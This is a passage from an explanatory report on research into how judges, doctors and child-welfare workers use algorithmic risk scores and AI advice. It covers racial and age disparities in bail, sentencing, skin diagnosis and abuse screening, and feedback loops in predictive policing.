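Of the 1,500 white defendants, 660 (44%) now avoid money bail, 450 in the rural county and 210 in the city. Of the 500 Black defendants, 190 (38%) do, 50 in the rural county and 140 in the city. A six-point racial gap has opened across the two counties combined, although white and Black defendants avoid money bail at the same rate within each county. The rural county's 20-point improvement mostly benefits white people because 60% of the white defendants are there, but only 20% of the Black defendants.

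When judges treat the races alike within each county, the change in the overall gap is

change in gap = sum over counties of (share of white defendants there − share of Black defendants there) × change in that county's rate

The gap here is 0.4 × 20 − 0.4 × 5 = 6 points. If the city county had changed most, the gap would have been six points in favour of Black defendants.

Black defendants did benefit less from the reform, so the six-point gap is real. But training judges to treat defendants with the same score alike would not reduce it, because judges already do this. The gap would close only if the city's judges became as lenient as the rural ones.

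### Separating the recommendation from the score

Most courts that adopt a risk tool start receiving predictions and recommendations on the same day, so researchers studying the change cannot separate their effects. Kentucky's judges already had access to the risk levels before the law added a recommendation. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this sequence to estimate the effect of the recommendation alone. Her data covered about 131,000 bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013, when the checklist did not change. She excluded minor offences for which the same law required police to issue a citation instead of making an arrest.

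She first compared defendants by risk level. After the law, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%. High-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation, saw no similar increase.

Her second comparison was between defendants just below and just above the cut-off. A defendant with a score of 13 was labeled "moderate" and got the lenient recommendation, while one with a score of 14 was labeled "high" and did not. After the law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to waive money bail just below the cut-off than just above it. Some of that gap came from the labels, and some from the higher rate of felony convictions among defendants just above the cut-off. But both of these differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting this earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage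 points for the recommendation. Judges waived money bail for 16% of defendants with a score of 14, so 6.2 percentage points is an increase of about 40%.

Before the law, officers and judges could leave the risk level out of their conversation. The law made them discuss it, so part of the 6.2 points might come from judges who were hearing the level for the first time. To estimate how often judges had used it before, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. Leniency jumped there by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after. If every judge heard the level after the law, the ratio of the two jumps implies that judges had used it in about 80% of cases beforehand.

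The 6.2 points then contain the effect of the recommendation, R, plus one-fifth of L, the effect of the label "moderate" instead of "high":

R = 6.2 − 0.2 × L

The jump of 6.5 points before the law included 80% of L, so L is at most 6.5/0.8, or 8.1 points. R is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points, so the recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common for defendants near the cut-off. This range uses the central estimates and excludes sampling error. The true uncertainty is wider, because Albright had less than three months of data from before the law and the difference between 7.9 and 9.9 is not statistically significant.

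Albright found further support for the result in a simpler check of people charged with a minor offence who had no risk factors. Judges would know these people were low-risk without the checklist, so hearing the risk level should have made little difference. But the share who avoided money bail rose from 66% to about 81%.

Albright suggests that the recommendation shielded judges from some of the blame for lenient decisions that went wrong. When a released defendant commits a crime, the public can see the judge's mistake, but nobody can tell whether a jailed defendant would have stayed out of trouble. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct and the judge would suffer 10 units of blame for it, an expected 2 units. Money bail has a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, which the judge considers as bad as 3 units of blame, an expected 1.5, so the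 judge sets bail. If the recommendation reduces the blame for misconduct from 10 units to 6, the expected blame for leniency falls to 1.2 and the judge waives bail, although the estimate of risk has not changed.

Some judges may also have followed the recommendation out of respect for the law, since it came from the state legislature, or to avoid having to give a reason for overriding it. The bail records don't show which motives applied, but they do show that a tool's recommendations can affect decisions separately from its predictions. Kentucky's legislature chose a cut-off of 14 points. With the same scores, a cut-off of 4 would have roughly matched what judges were already doing. Albright also cites a study of American immigration detention, where releases fell by half after the authorities removed a recommendation to release, though the predictions changed at the same time.

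### Whether Kentucky's judges treated the races differently

An earlier draft, Albright (2024), divided the Kentucky results by race. The law raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, Black and white defendants with the same risk score often had similar chances of avoiding money bail. Afterwards, white defendants were more likely to avoid it at every score that qualified for the recommendation, while there was no consistent gap among high-risk defendants.

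Different scores therefore cannot explain most of the gap. Black defendants did have higher scores, averaging 6.4 points against 5.3. If judges had always followed the recommendation against money bail and set it for everyone else, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely to avoid it. In practice they were 9.3 percentage points less likely (36.7% against 46%).

In slides for a talk on the paper, Albright says that judges deviated from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with identical scores. According to the draft, the eight-point difference in the law's effect arose mostly because Black defendants tended to face judges whose decisions had changed less, rather than because a typical judge treated the two groups differently. When Albright compared defendants who came before the same judge, the difference shrank to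 about two points and was no longer statistically significant. Black defendants made up less than 5% of defendants in more than half of Kentucky's counties and more than 30% in a handful.

This agrees with Stevenson's finding. It also weakens her remark to The Intercept that Kentucky judges took a "moderate risk" label as a worse sign in Black defendants. The Kentucky data do not clearly show such unequal treatment, although a two-point difference within judges is compatible with some of it, and laboratory participants did respond unequally to scores.

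Among 113 judges with enough cases, those whose share of Black defendants was ten percentage points higher increased their leniency by about four points less. Kentucky elects its judges, and Albright suggests that a recommendation may protect them less from criticism in racially mixed places. But the relationship was no longer statistically significant after she accounted for whether a county was rural. Rural judges may have responded more for reasons unrelated to race, such as a smaller caseload or closer contact with pretrial officers.

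Later drafts omit the racial analysis. Albright's November 2024 abstract does not mention it, and the April 2025 draft uses race only as a control variable. The estimated effect near the cut-off also fell over the same period, from about 50% to between 30% and 40%. Removing a result from a paper does not retract it, and Stevenson reached a similar conclusion by a different method. But she studied the same reform in the same courts, so her analysis is not evidence from a second place.

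### Virginia's sentencing scores

In the early 2000s Virginia gave its judges risk scores for people convicted of nonviolent felonies. A low score came with a recommendation to divert the person from jail or prison to a lighter punishment. The score took account of age but not race.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, first checked whether judges in Virginia paid attention to the state's risk assessment tool. They compared defendants just below the cut-off, who were recommended for diversion from jail or prison, with those just above it, who were nearly identical except for the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Yet fewer than half of all defendants recommended for diversion received it. Garrett and Monahan (2020), in *Judging Risk*, also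 found that use of the scores in Virginia varied widely, and that judges were divided about whether risk assessment belonged in sentencing.

Stevenson and Doleac measured the overall effect by comparing how sentences changed for defendants who were eligible for a score and those who were not. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, so total incarceration stayed about the same. The researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

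Statewide, the study found no evidence that the scores had changed the racial disparity in sentences, though its margin of error allowed for a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. The disparity grew in the courts where a low score increased leniency the most near the cut-off. The Equal Justice Initiative, an American legal non-profit, reports that Black defendants in those courts became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than otherwise equivalent white defendants, and that their sentences became 17% longer.

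Stevenson and Doleac give two reasons. The first is that Black defendants had higher scores on average, so following the scores closely would widen the gap even if judges treated defendants with the same score alike. The second is that judges were more likely to be lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores.

The result for the most responsive courts is less certain than the statewide one. Courts that follow scores closely may differ from others in many ways, and Stevenson and Doleac had to identify them from noisy estimates of each judge's behaviour. The figures also come from the 2019 draft. In another version, they report that judges followed lenient recommendations more often for white defendants, but that the tool neither widened nor narrowed an already large disparity. The abstract of the 2024 published version does not mention race.

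Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports compatible findings from a separate analysis of more than 50,000 Virginia drug, fraud and larceny convictions. Judges who used the scores imposed markedly less jail time but still appeared to discriminate against Black offenders. That discrimination may have been just as severe before courts adopted the scores.

### How judges softened the effect on young defendants

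Virginia's scores put young people at a much greater disadvantage than Black people. Age is one of the best predictors of crime, and defendants under 23 scored far higher than older ones. Stevenson and Doleac estimated how much the scores widened the gap between young and older defendants and simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation.

| Increase for young defendants relative to older ones | What happened | If judges had always complied |
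|---|---|---|
| Chance of incarceration | 4 points | 15 points |
| Length of sentence | 12% | 53% |

Judges' overrides prevented nearly three-quarters of the increase in incarceration that the recommendations would have caused. Like poverty, youth can make a defendant seem less to blame but more likely to reoffend, and courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence.

The leniency also limited what the tool could achieve, because a risk score cannot reduce crime much if judges will not jail the group with the highest predicted risk. In the published version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac conclude that strict adherence to the tool would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young people's sentences. Whether the judges' departures were mistakes depends on whether a sentence should reflect blame as well as risk. The simulations suggested that full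 compliance might have slightly increased racial disparity, but that result was not robust.

Virginia also introduced a risk score for people convicted of sex offences. It could only raise the recommended maximum sentence, and only for high-risk people. Those just above the cut-off received sentences 34% longer than those just below, yet sentences for sex offenders fell on average after the state introduced the score. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score protected judges politically when they were lenient, which is close to Albright's explanation for Kentucky. Several judges told them in interviews that a judge faces worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who would not have reoffended.

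### A randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment

In 2013 Kentucky replaced its checklist with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that more than 40 American counties use to help set bail. The PSA adds up points for nine risk factors, compared with hundreds of inputs for COMPAS. The factors do not include race or sex, and the tool's designers derived the weights from 750,000 cases.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the judge was given the PSA in randomly chosen cases. The main doubt about the Kentucky and Virginia studies is that something else may have changed when courts adopted risk scores. Random assignment removes that doubt because, on average, the cases with and without the PSA differ only in whether the judge received it.

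Seeing the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions, on racial differences in those decisions, or on what defendants did afterwards. But it seemed to help the judge avoid unnecessarily harsh decisions for women at every level of risk, and to encourage stricter decisions for men with high scores. The tool therefore appeared to widen an existing gap between the sexes, although it did not use sex as an input. Imai and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, and effects on subgroups are more likely than the overall result to be due to chance.

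A null result for race in one county is also limited evidence about other places, because a tool can hardly change how a judge treats any group if the judge barely responds to it. In Virginia, the racial disparity grew where judges responded most, and a trial among judges who respond little would have missed that increase.

A later analysis of the trial found that the PSA's recommendations did not make the judge's decisions about whom to give cash bail more accurate. Replacing the judge with either the PSA or a large language model would have made these decisions worse. One possible reason is that, as Imai and colleagues had found, the PSA's recommendations might be unnecessarily harsh unless a new crime is considered much worse than needless detention.

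### Which judges improve on the algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied whether bail judges improved decisions by overriding an algorithm's recommendations. This is hard to measure because outcomes are recorded only for people who received a particular decision, a problem called *selective labels*. When a judge jails someone the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether that person would have missed court or committed a crime.

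Researchers can partly get around the problem in courts that assign cases to judges more or less at random, because each judge then sees a similar mix of defendants. Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 people whom the algorithm recommends for release. The stricter judge overrides 200 of the recommendations and releases 800 people, of whom 80 commit misconduct. The more lenient judge releases 900, of whom 90 do. The extra 100 people account for 10 cases of misconduct, the same 10% rate as among the other people released, so the stricter judge jailed people who were no riskier than average. If the lenient judge had instead seen 110 cases, the rate among the extra 100 would have been 30%, and the stricter judge's overrides would have identified more dangerous people. This calculation assumes that the lenient judge would also release everyone the stricter judge releases.

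Angelova and her co-authors used random assignment in this way and found that about 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% or so did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make better use of information that the algorithm lacked, and they were less likely to overreact to striking events. Albright cites an example from the same research, in which judges became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime.

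The finding that most judges override badly does not necessarily contradict the later analysis of the Wisconsin trial, in which the algorithm did worse than the judge, because the two studies cover different courts and compare different things. The Wisconsin analysis compares entire sets of decisions, including those on which the judge and the PSA agree, while Angelova, Dobbie and Yang look only at cases in which a judge departed from the recommendation. A single county may also have an unusually good judge. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang find that the overrides of about one judge in ten do good. This is the most useful part of their result, and an average over all judges would hide it by suggesting that overrides do harm.

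### What each design can identify

These studies use five kinds of comparison, and each is suited to a different question.

| Comparison | What it can identify | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The same courts before and after a reform | The combined effect of everything in the reform | Other events may have changed decisions at the same time |
| Changes for defendants the reform covers and for those it does not | The effect on everyone covered | The two groups might have drifted apart anyway |
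| Defendants just above and just below a cut-off | The effect of a recommendation on borderline cases | The effect on people far from the cut-off may differ |
| Cases that randomly do or do not come with a score | The effect of showing the score in that court | Judges elsewhere may respond differently |
| Judges who receive similar cases by chance | Whether each judge's overrides are better than the algorithm | Requires assumptions about what jailed defendants would have done |

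The comparison at Virginia's cut-off is convincing evidence that the recommendation changed sentences, but it cannot show whether introducing the tool widened the racial gap. A judge might be lenient to everyone just below the cut-off and harsh to everyone just above it without changing the average racial gap. Stevenson and Doleac therefore needed the comparison with defendants who did not get a score, although it rests on stronger assumptions.

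None of these designs removes the difficulty of averaging over courts. The change in a statewide gap has two parts:

change in statewide gap = average change in the gaps within courts + effect of courts changing by different amounts

In the invented Kentucky example, the first part is zero and the second is six points, so the gap grows statewide without growing in any court. Gaps can also change within courts while the statewide gap barely moves. Suppose Virginia's most responsive courts handled a quarter of all cases, and the racial gap in incarceration grew by 4 points in those courts and shrank by 1.3 points in the others. If each group's defendants were spread across the courts in the same proportions, the statewide change would be almost zero, since a quarter of 4 and three-quarters of 1.3 are both about 1. Even if the gap had not changed in the other courts, it would have grown by only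 one point statewide, which could fall within an ordinary margin of error.

An evaluation of a risk tool should therefore report both parts separately, along with how closely each court followed the recommendations. This is difficult for small courts. More than half of Kentucky's counties had so few Black defendants that an estimate of the racial gap in any one of them would be mostly noise. Researchers can group similar courts, as Stevenson and Doleac did, but they should choose the groups before looking at the disparities. Otherwise, with enough courts, they could find one group in which the gap widened and another in which it narrowed even if the tool had no effect.

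## Evidence from medicine and child welfare

Virginia's judges softened their tool's effect on young defendants, but the racial gap grew in the courts that responded most to the tool. Studies of doctors and child-welfare workers also found mixed results. In an experiment on skin disease, help from an even-handed model widened a gap between patients with light and dark skin. At a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, workers' decisions were less racially unequal than the tool's ratings.

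### Skin disease on light and dark skin

The rash of Lyme disease is typically red or pink on light skin but can look brown, purple or black on dark skin. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model that recognizes skin diseases equally well on light and dark skin would help doctors equally with both. They recruited participants from 39 countries, including 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors, and showed them photographs from a set of 364, about a third of which showed dark skin. Doctors typed up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, starting with the most likely. They then saw the model's suggestion and could ignore it, add it to their list or make it their leading diagnosis.

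Eight diseases made up 78% of the images. On these, the model's accuracy was 56% for light-skin images and 58% for dark-skin ones, so it was neutral by the test of equal accuracy. The table gives accuracy on the same eight diseases for the 296 dermatologists and 350 primary-care doctors who completed at least ten diagnoses and passed an attention check.

| | Alone | With the model |
|---|---|---|
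| Dermatologists, leading diagnosis correct | 27% | 36% |
| Primary-care doctors, leading diagnosis correct | 13% | 22% |
| Dermatologists, correct disease on the list | 37% | 60% |
| Primary-care doctors, correct disease on the list | 17% | 47% |

Without the model's suggestions, dermatologists' leading diagnoses were five percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin, and primary-care doctors' were three points less accurate. The suggestions widened the primary-care doctors' gap by five points, both for the leading diagnosis (p = 0.008) and for the whole list of diagnoses (p = 0.048). Groh and colleagues detected no widening among dermatologists.

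A significant change in one group but not in the other does not show that the groups differ. In a direct comparison for the leading diagnosis, the dermatologists' gap moved four points in dark-skinned patients' favour relative to the primary-care doctors' gap, which could easily be chance (p = 0.227). For the whole list of diagnoses, the difference was eight points (p = 0.034). The evidence that expertise mattered therefore comes mainly from the whole-list comparison.

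If doctors adopt equally good suggestions at the same rate for light and dark skin, the suggestions should help most where doctors know least. Suppose, with numbers close to those in the experiment, that primary-care doctors alone are right on 15% of light-skin images and 12% of dark-skin images, and that the model is right on 57% of the images they get wrong. If they adopt one in five of its correct suggestions in both groups, their accuracy rises to 24.7% and 22.0%, and the gap shrinks from 3 points to 2.7. For the gap to grow to eight points, they would have to adopt correct suggestions about half as often on dark skin, for example 12% of the time compared with 23% on light skin.

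Doctors being worse at thinking of the right disease unaided therefore cannot explain the result. Primary-care doctors probably also found it harder to recognize when a suggested disease was correct on dark skin. Kenyan business owners needed a similar skill to choose among an AI adviser's suggestions. A larger share of the model's correct answers on dark skin might also have been for images that doctors already got right. But doctors got so few right that, on these numbers, this could account for at most about two of the five points.

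Groh and colleagues offer a related explanation, which they did not test: a suggestion from the model makes doctors consider a disease, and generalists may not know what they can rule out on dark skin. Two-thirds of the primary-care doctors said they had not had enough training in diagnosing non-white patients, compared with a third of the dermatologists. Primary-care doctors who saw mostly or only white patients were seven percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light. But they made those diagnoses without the model's help, so the gap does not show that inexperience made them use the model less well.

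The gap is probably smaller in ordinary practice than in the experiment. Dermatologists chose the eight diseases partly because they expected doctors to diagnose them less accurately on dark skin, and doctors working from a single photograph could not question or examine the patient. Primary-care doctors were 4.4 percentage points more likely to say they would refer a dark-skinned patient to a dermatologist, which could catch some of the missed diagnoses.

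### Chest pain and a language model

Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, tested advice from GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, and found no such widening. Fifty American doctors watched an actor describe chest pain. The researchers randomly showed half of them a white man and half a Black woman reading the same script, without telling them that the patient varied. The doctors answered four multiple-choice questions about risk and treatment. After each answer, they either read a prepared response from GPT-4 or questioned it directly, and could then change their answer. When the researchers queried the model repeatedly, its recommendations did not depend on the patient's stated race or sex.

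Doctors' scores rose from 47% to 65% for the white man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman. Both gains round to 18 points, and the difference between them was not statistically significant (p = 0.88). The gap of about 16 points in the Black woman's favour hardly changed. An earlier study with the same videos had found bias in doctors' answers. Goh and colleagues suggest that their own participants may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching them on a video call.

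With only 25 doctors seeing each patient, the trial could easily have missed a difference of five points like the one in the skin experiment. The patients also differed in both race and sex, so an effect of one could have cancelled an effect of the other. If the null result is right, the task may explain it. The guideline for chest pain was the same for both patients, so doctors could check GPT-4's advice without special knowledge of either group, but checking a suggested skin disease requires such knowledge.

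### A child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, receives thousands of reports a year that someone may be abusing or neglecting a child. State law requires an investigation of alleged abuse. For most other reports, which mainly concern neglect, a call screener and a supervisor decide whether to investigate. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county records, such as earlier reports and time in jail, to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. The first version predicted whether, within two years, someone would report the child again or the county would remove the child from home. Both outcomes are imperfect stand-ins for neglect, as arrests are for crime.

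The tool is neutral in the limited sense that it does not use race as an input. A score of 15 or more counts as high. When the predicted risk of removal is 18 to 20, the top range, investigation is the default, and screeners need a supervisor's approval to close the report without one.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared workers' decisions with a hypothetical rule of investigating every case with a high score. The county then supplied better data, and the *Extended Analysis* of that paper (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) recalculated the results. The table uses the corrected data. Its first and third rows show the results of applying two other possible rules to the same counts.

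| Who would be investigated | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those in the default range | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 points |
| All with high scores | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| All with medium or high scores | 89.7% | 75.8% | 13.9 points |
| Those whom workers chose, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Those whom workers chose, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |

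The researchers' rule produces the largest gap of the three and would select more families for investigation than workers did. Workers' decisions were less unequal than those of any of the three rules.

The overall racial gap in workers' decisions was smaller than the tool's because workers followed the ratings loosely. In the original, uncorrected data, a high rating raised the chance of an investigation by only about 25 percentage points. If workers had treated both races identically within each rating band, following the tool this loosely would have cut its 20-point gap to about 5 points. But they were slightly more likely to investigate a Black child than a white child in the same band, perhaps because Black children in the same band had higher scores. They investigated 68% of Black children and 65% of white children with high ratings, and 45% and 40% of those with lower ratings. These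 differences raised the gap to 9 points.

Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed 13 screeners and supervisors in 2021 to learn why they departed from the scores. Workers said the tool ignored the caller's allegations and scored families too high if they had often used public services. One family scored 20, but a caseworker wanted to close the report because the child was already in custody and a home visit would achieve nothing. Another scored only 11, but a caseworker recommended an investigation because the report combined alleged drug use, young children, earlier truancy and neglected teeth. Some workers said they took account of racial bias among callers, while others said they paid no attention to race. The researchers had shown the workers figures on racial disparities, and the decisions in the data were at least three years old, so the interviews are better evidence of what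 workers notice than of what narrowed the gap.

It is unclear whether workers' decisions were also more accurate. In the original analysis, the tool alone was correct for 51.0% of children and workers for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the tool was correct for 48.4% and workers for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer conclude that either was more accurate. They also point out that this measure is based on the outcomes the tool predicts, which are not the ones workers say they are trying to prevent.

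### When the tool was wrong

During the tool's first 17 months, a software fault caused some of the county's records to reach the model as zeros, so workers saw scores that differed from the correct ones. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with workers' decisions to show how workers responded to the errors.

Workers overrode 34% of the tool's default decisions to investigate, and 43% of those the tool had made by mistake. They did better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. After investigating, the county opened a case for more than half of the children in this range whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that workers had chosen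 well.

Workers still had the caller's account and the correct records, so anyone who judged a family from those would have departed from the wrong scores even without noticing the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access helped, along with workers' experience of deciding without a score, but they could not test either explanation. Racial disparities changed little after the tool arrived. Workers investigated slightly fewer Black children and slightly more white children, and there was no sign that they followed the default more readily for Black families.

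### What the tool itself changed

Comparing workers' decisions with those the tool would make alone does not show whether introducing the tool made decisions more equal. In Stapleton and colleagues' corrected data, the gap fell only slightly, from 7.8 to 7.1 points. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) examined 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 and found a larger fall. Before the tool, workers were 10.9 points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children, and the tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. The estimates may differ because Rittenhouse and colleagues counted reports instead of children and had five more years of data from before the tool.

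The gap narrowed most among reports with scores of 18 to 20, where investigation was usually the default. In that group it fell by 6.0 points, about two-thirds, and stayed lower, while the gap across all reports partly returned in later years.

A default can narrow a gap between groups even if it changes the same share of decisions for each. Suppose workers would investigate 70% of high-scoring Black families and 60% of high-scoring white families, and the default reverses half of their decisions not to investigate. The rates rise to 85% and 80%, and the gap halves from 10 percentage points to 5. In De-Arteaga and colleagues' data, the share investigated in the default range rose from 58% to 71%, so the default reversed about a third of the decisions not to investigate. If it had reversed the same share for both groups, the gap would have shrunk by about a third. The gap shrank by two-thirds,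 which suggests that the default reversed a larger share of the decisions about white families, although the two studies define the range slightly differently.

After the county began using the tool, the share of reports that workers closed without investigating, but that were followed by a child's removal within six months, fell by 22% for white families and 11% for Black families. This also suggests that much of the narrowing at the top of the scale came from investigating more white families. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the investigations helped their children.

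Rittenhouse and colleagues also estimate that the tool cut the racial gap in removals within three months by 1.7 percentage points, or about half. Their comparison group was abuse allegations, which the county always investigates. The estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein built the tool under contract to the county, so an independent replication would be valuable.

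*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) avoids the difficulty of comparing different years by using a randomized trial of a similar tool in a large, mostly white Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers discuss each report there, and they could see a risk score for randomly chosen families. The score came with no default, and showing it did not change the overall share of families investigated. Among the 4,681 children in the trial, those in families with a score available had 21% fewer later hospital admissions for injury, though the evidence for this outcome is moderate (p = 0.068).

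Without the score, teams investigated Black children nearly twice as often as other children with similar predicted risk. With it, they investigated low-scoring Black children at about the same rate as other low-scoring children. But the trial included only about 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23, so the estimated 13-point fall in investigations of Black children overall is imprecise. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also appeared to shrink by half or more, but none of these changes was statistically significant. An earlier draft reported strong significance because of a software error.

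### Why people widened one gap and narrowed another

People in both settings did not simply average their own judgement with the model's, because the resulting gap would then have fallen between theirs and the model's. Primary-care doctors were about three points less accurate on dark skin without the model and about eight points less accurate with its help, although the model itself was two points more accurate on dark skin. In Allegheny, the gap was 7.8 points for workers before the tool, 17.9 for the rule based on high scores, and 7.1 for workers with the tool.

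The best-supported explanation for the child-welfare results is that workers had information the model lacked. In both counties, they knew what the caller had alleged, which the score did not include. In the skin experiment, doctors and the model had the same photograph, so doctors could add only their skill. The Allegheny software fault partly tested this explanation. Workers' decisions followed the correct records even when the score did not, which showed that people use extra information but not that using it narrows racial gaps. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills analysed the teams' written notes and found that the score seemed to draw attention to family structure and recent changes at home. The benefits were also greatest in complicated cases. But nobody has randomly given some workers the extra information and withheld it from others.

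The evidence on doctors' skill with each group of patients comes from comparing dermatologists with primary-care doctors, who differ in many other ways. A direct test would be to train a random half of the primary-care doctors to diagnose disease on dark skin, then offer the model to all of them.

The time available for each decision is a weaker explanation. Kentucky's judges decided bail within minutes by telephone, while Allegheny's screeners could search records and consult colleagues. But Colorado's teams also had only minutes for each family, and there is no sign that the score widened the racial gap there. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure made people rely more on automated advice, though none of these studies varied the time available and measured the effect on a gap between groups.

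The consequences of an error may matter more. Screeners, like bail judges, may be blamed when leniency leads to harm, whereas a needless investigation mostly harms the family. Allegheny's default also makes it harder not to investigate, because the screener must get a supervisor's approval. The gap shrank most where the default applied, which fits this explanation but does not test it separately, because the families affected also had the highest scores and screeners saw a high-risk warning instead of a number.

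Allegheny also differs from Kentucky, where the racial gap grew mainly because judges in mostly white counties changed their decisions most. Allegheny's screeners all work in one office, so differences between places in how closely people followed the tool could not widen the gap. Among the 29 screeners who handled enough calls both before and after the tool arrived, racial gaps in decisions also varied less from one screener to the next afterwards.

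## When a model's decisions shape the data it learns from

The studies described so far mostly treat a model's data as fixed. But a child-welfare tool influences which families a county investigates, and the findings go into the records developers use to build the next version. This is a *feedback loop*, a process in which decisions based on a model change the data or the people the model is later applied to. Policing is the most studied case, because officers record some crimes only when they are there to see them.

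The best-known predictive policing software in the United States is PredPol, which divides a city into squares 500 feet across and picks out those with the highest predicted crime for the next shift, for officers to patrol when they have time. It uses only the type, place and time of past crimes, so it is neutral in the sense that it has no information about anyone's race. Each recorded crime raises the predicted rate in its square, and the increase fades over the following days. Victims report most burglaries regardless of where police patrol, but police usually learn of drug possession only by finding it.

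### Two districts and an urn

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues reduce the problem to one officer and two districts, north and south. They represent the crime records as an urn containing a red ball for each recorded crime in the north and a black ball for each one in the south. Each morning the department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, the department adds another ball of that colour. In the simplest version, residents report no crimes, and the officer finds crime at each district's true rate.

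Suppose the districts have equal crime, but the urn starts with six red balls and four black ones. The officer goes north 60% of the time, so the next recorded crime has a 60% chance of being in the north, which would raise the north's share of the records to 7 in 11 (64%). It has a 40% chance of being in the south, which would lower the north's share to 6 in 11 (55%). The average of these two results, weighted by their chances, is exactly 60%. Each later recorded crime also leaves the expected share unchanged, so the records don't tend to move towards the correct 50%.

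In any single run, the share varies widely at first and then settles, because each new ball matters less as the urn fills. The final share follows a beta distribution determined by the starting counts. If the urn starts with six and four balls, the north ends up with more than half of the patrols in about three runs out of four. If it starts with 60 and 40, the north's share usually settles between 50% and 70%. A longer record therefore makes an old imbalance harder to shift, even if the imbalance never reflected a real difference in crime. If the department had chosen a district by tossing a fair coin each day, the records would have converged on each district's true share of crime.

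Now suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to the north and 11% of visits to the south. Ensign and her co-authors assume the goal is to patrol in proportion to crime, which would give the south 52.4% of visits. They prove that the south eventually gets all of them because its balls multiply slightly faster, though this can take a very long time. The table shows how the south's share grows if each district starts with ten balls and both counts increase at their expected rates. These figures are not from the study.

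| Visits so far | South's share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 330 | 52.4% (the correct share) |
| 1,950 | 56% |
| 24,200 | 61% |
| 281,000 | 67% |

The last row takes about 770 years at one visit a day, or just under eight years if a department makes 100 visits a day. The proof therefore establishes the eventual outcome of the process, but not that it would happen before the software is replaced.

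Patrols converge on one district faster when the difference in crime is larger or when the model discards older data. Ensign and colleagues ran an urn model, in which balls represent crime records, with estimates of drug use in two areas of Oakland, California. One area had 31% more drug use than the other. To imitate PredPol, which learns only from recent data, they gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Over 1,000 simulated days, the patrols converged on the area with more drug use, which should have received 57% of them based on its share of drug use. If a department always patrolled the district with more records, and only crimes discovered by officers were added to those records, it would never visit the other district.

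Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, since they enter the data wherever the officer is. Let d be the rate at which an officer discovers crime in a district, r the rate at which residents report it, and x the first district's share of patrols. If reports and discoveries count equally, x settles where it matches that district's share of new records:

x = (d₁x + r₁)/(d₁x + d₂(1 − x) + r₁ + r₂)

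With the Oakland rates for both discoveries and reports, x is 60%, compared with the correct 57%. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, the south gets 53.6% instead of 52.4%. Ensign's team correctly emphasize that reports do not remove the error, but an error of one to three percentage points is far smaller than a runaway loop would produce. In their simulations, however, PredPol itself still seemed prone to runaway feedback when many of the crimes came from reports. All of these results assume that residents of both districts report the same share of crimes.

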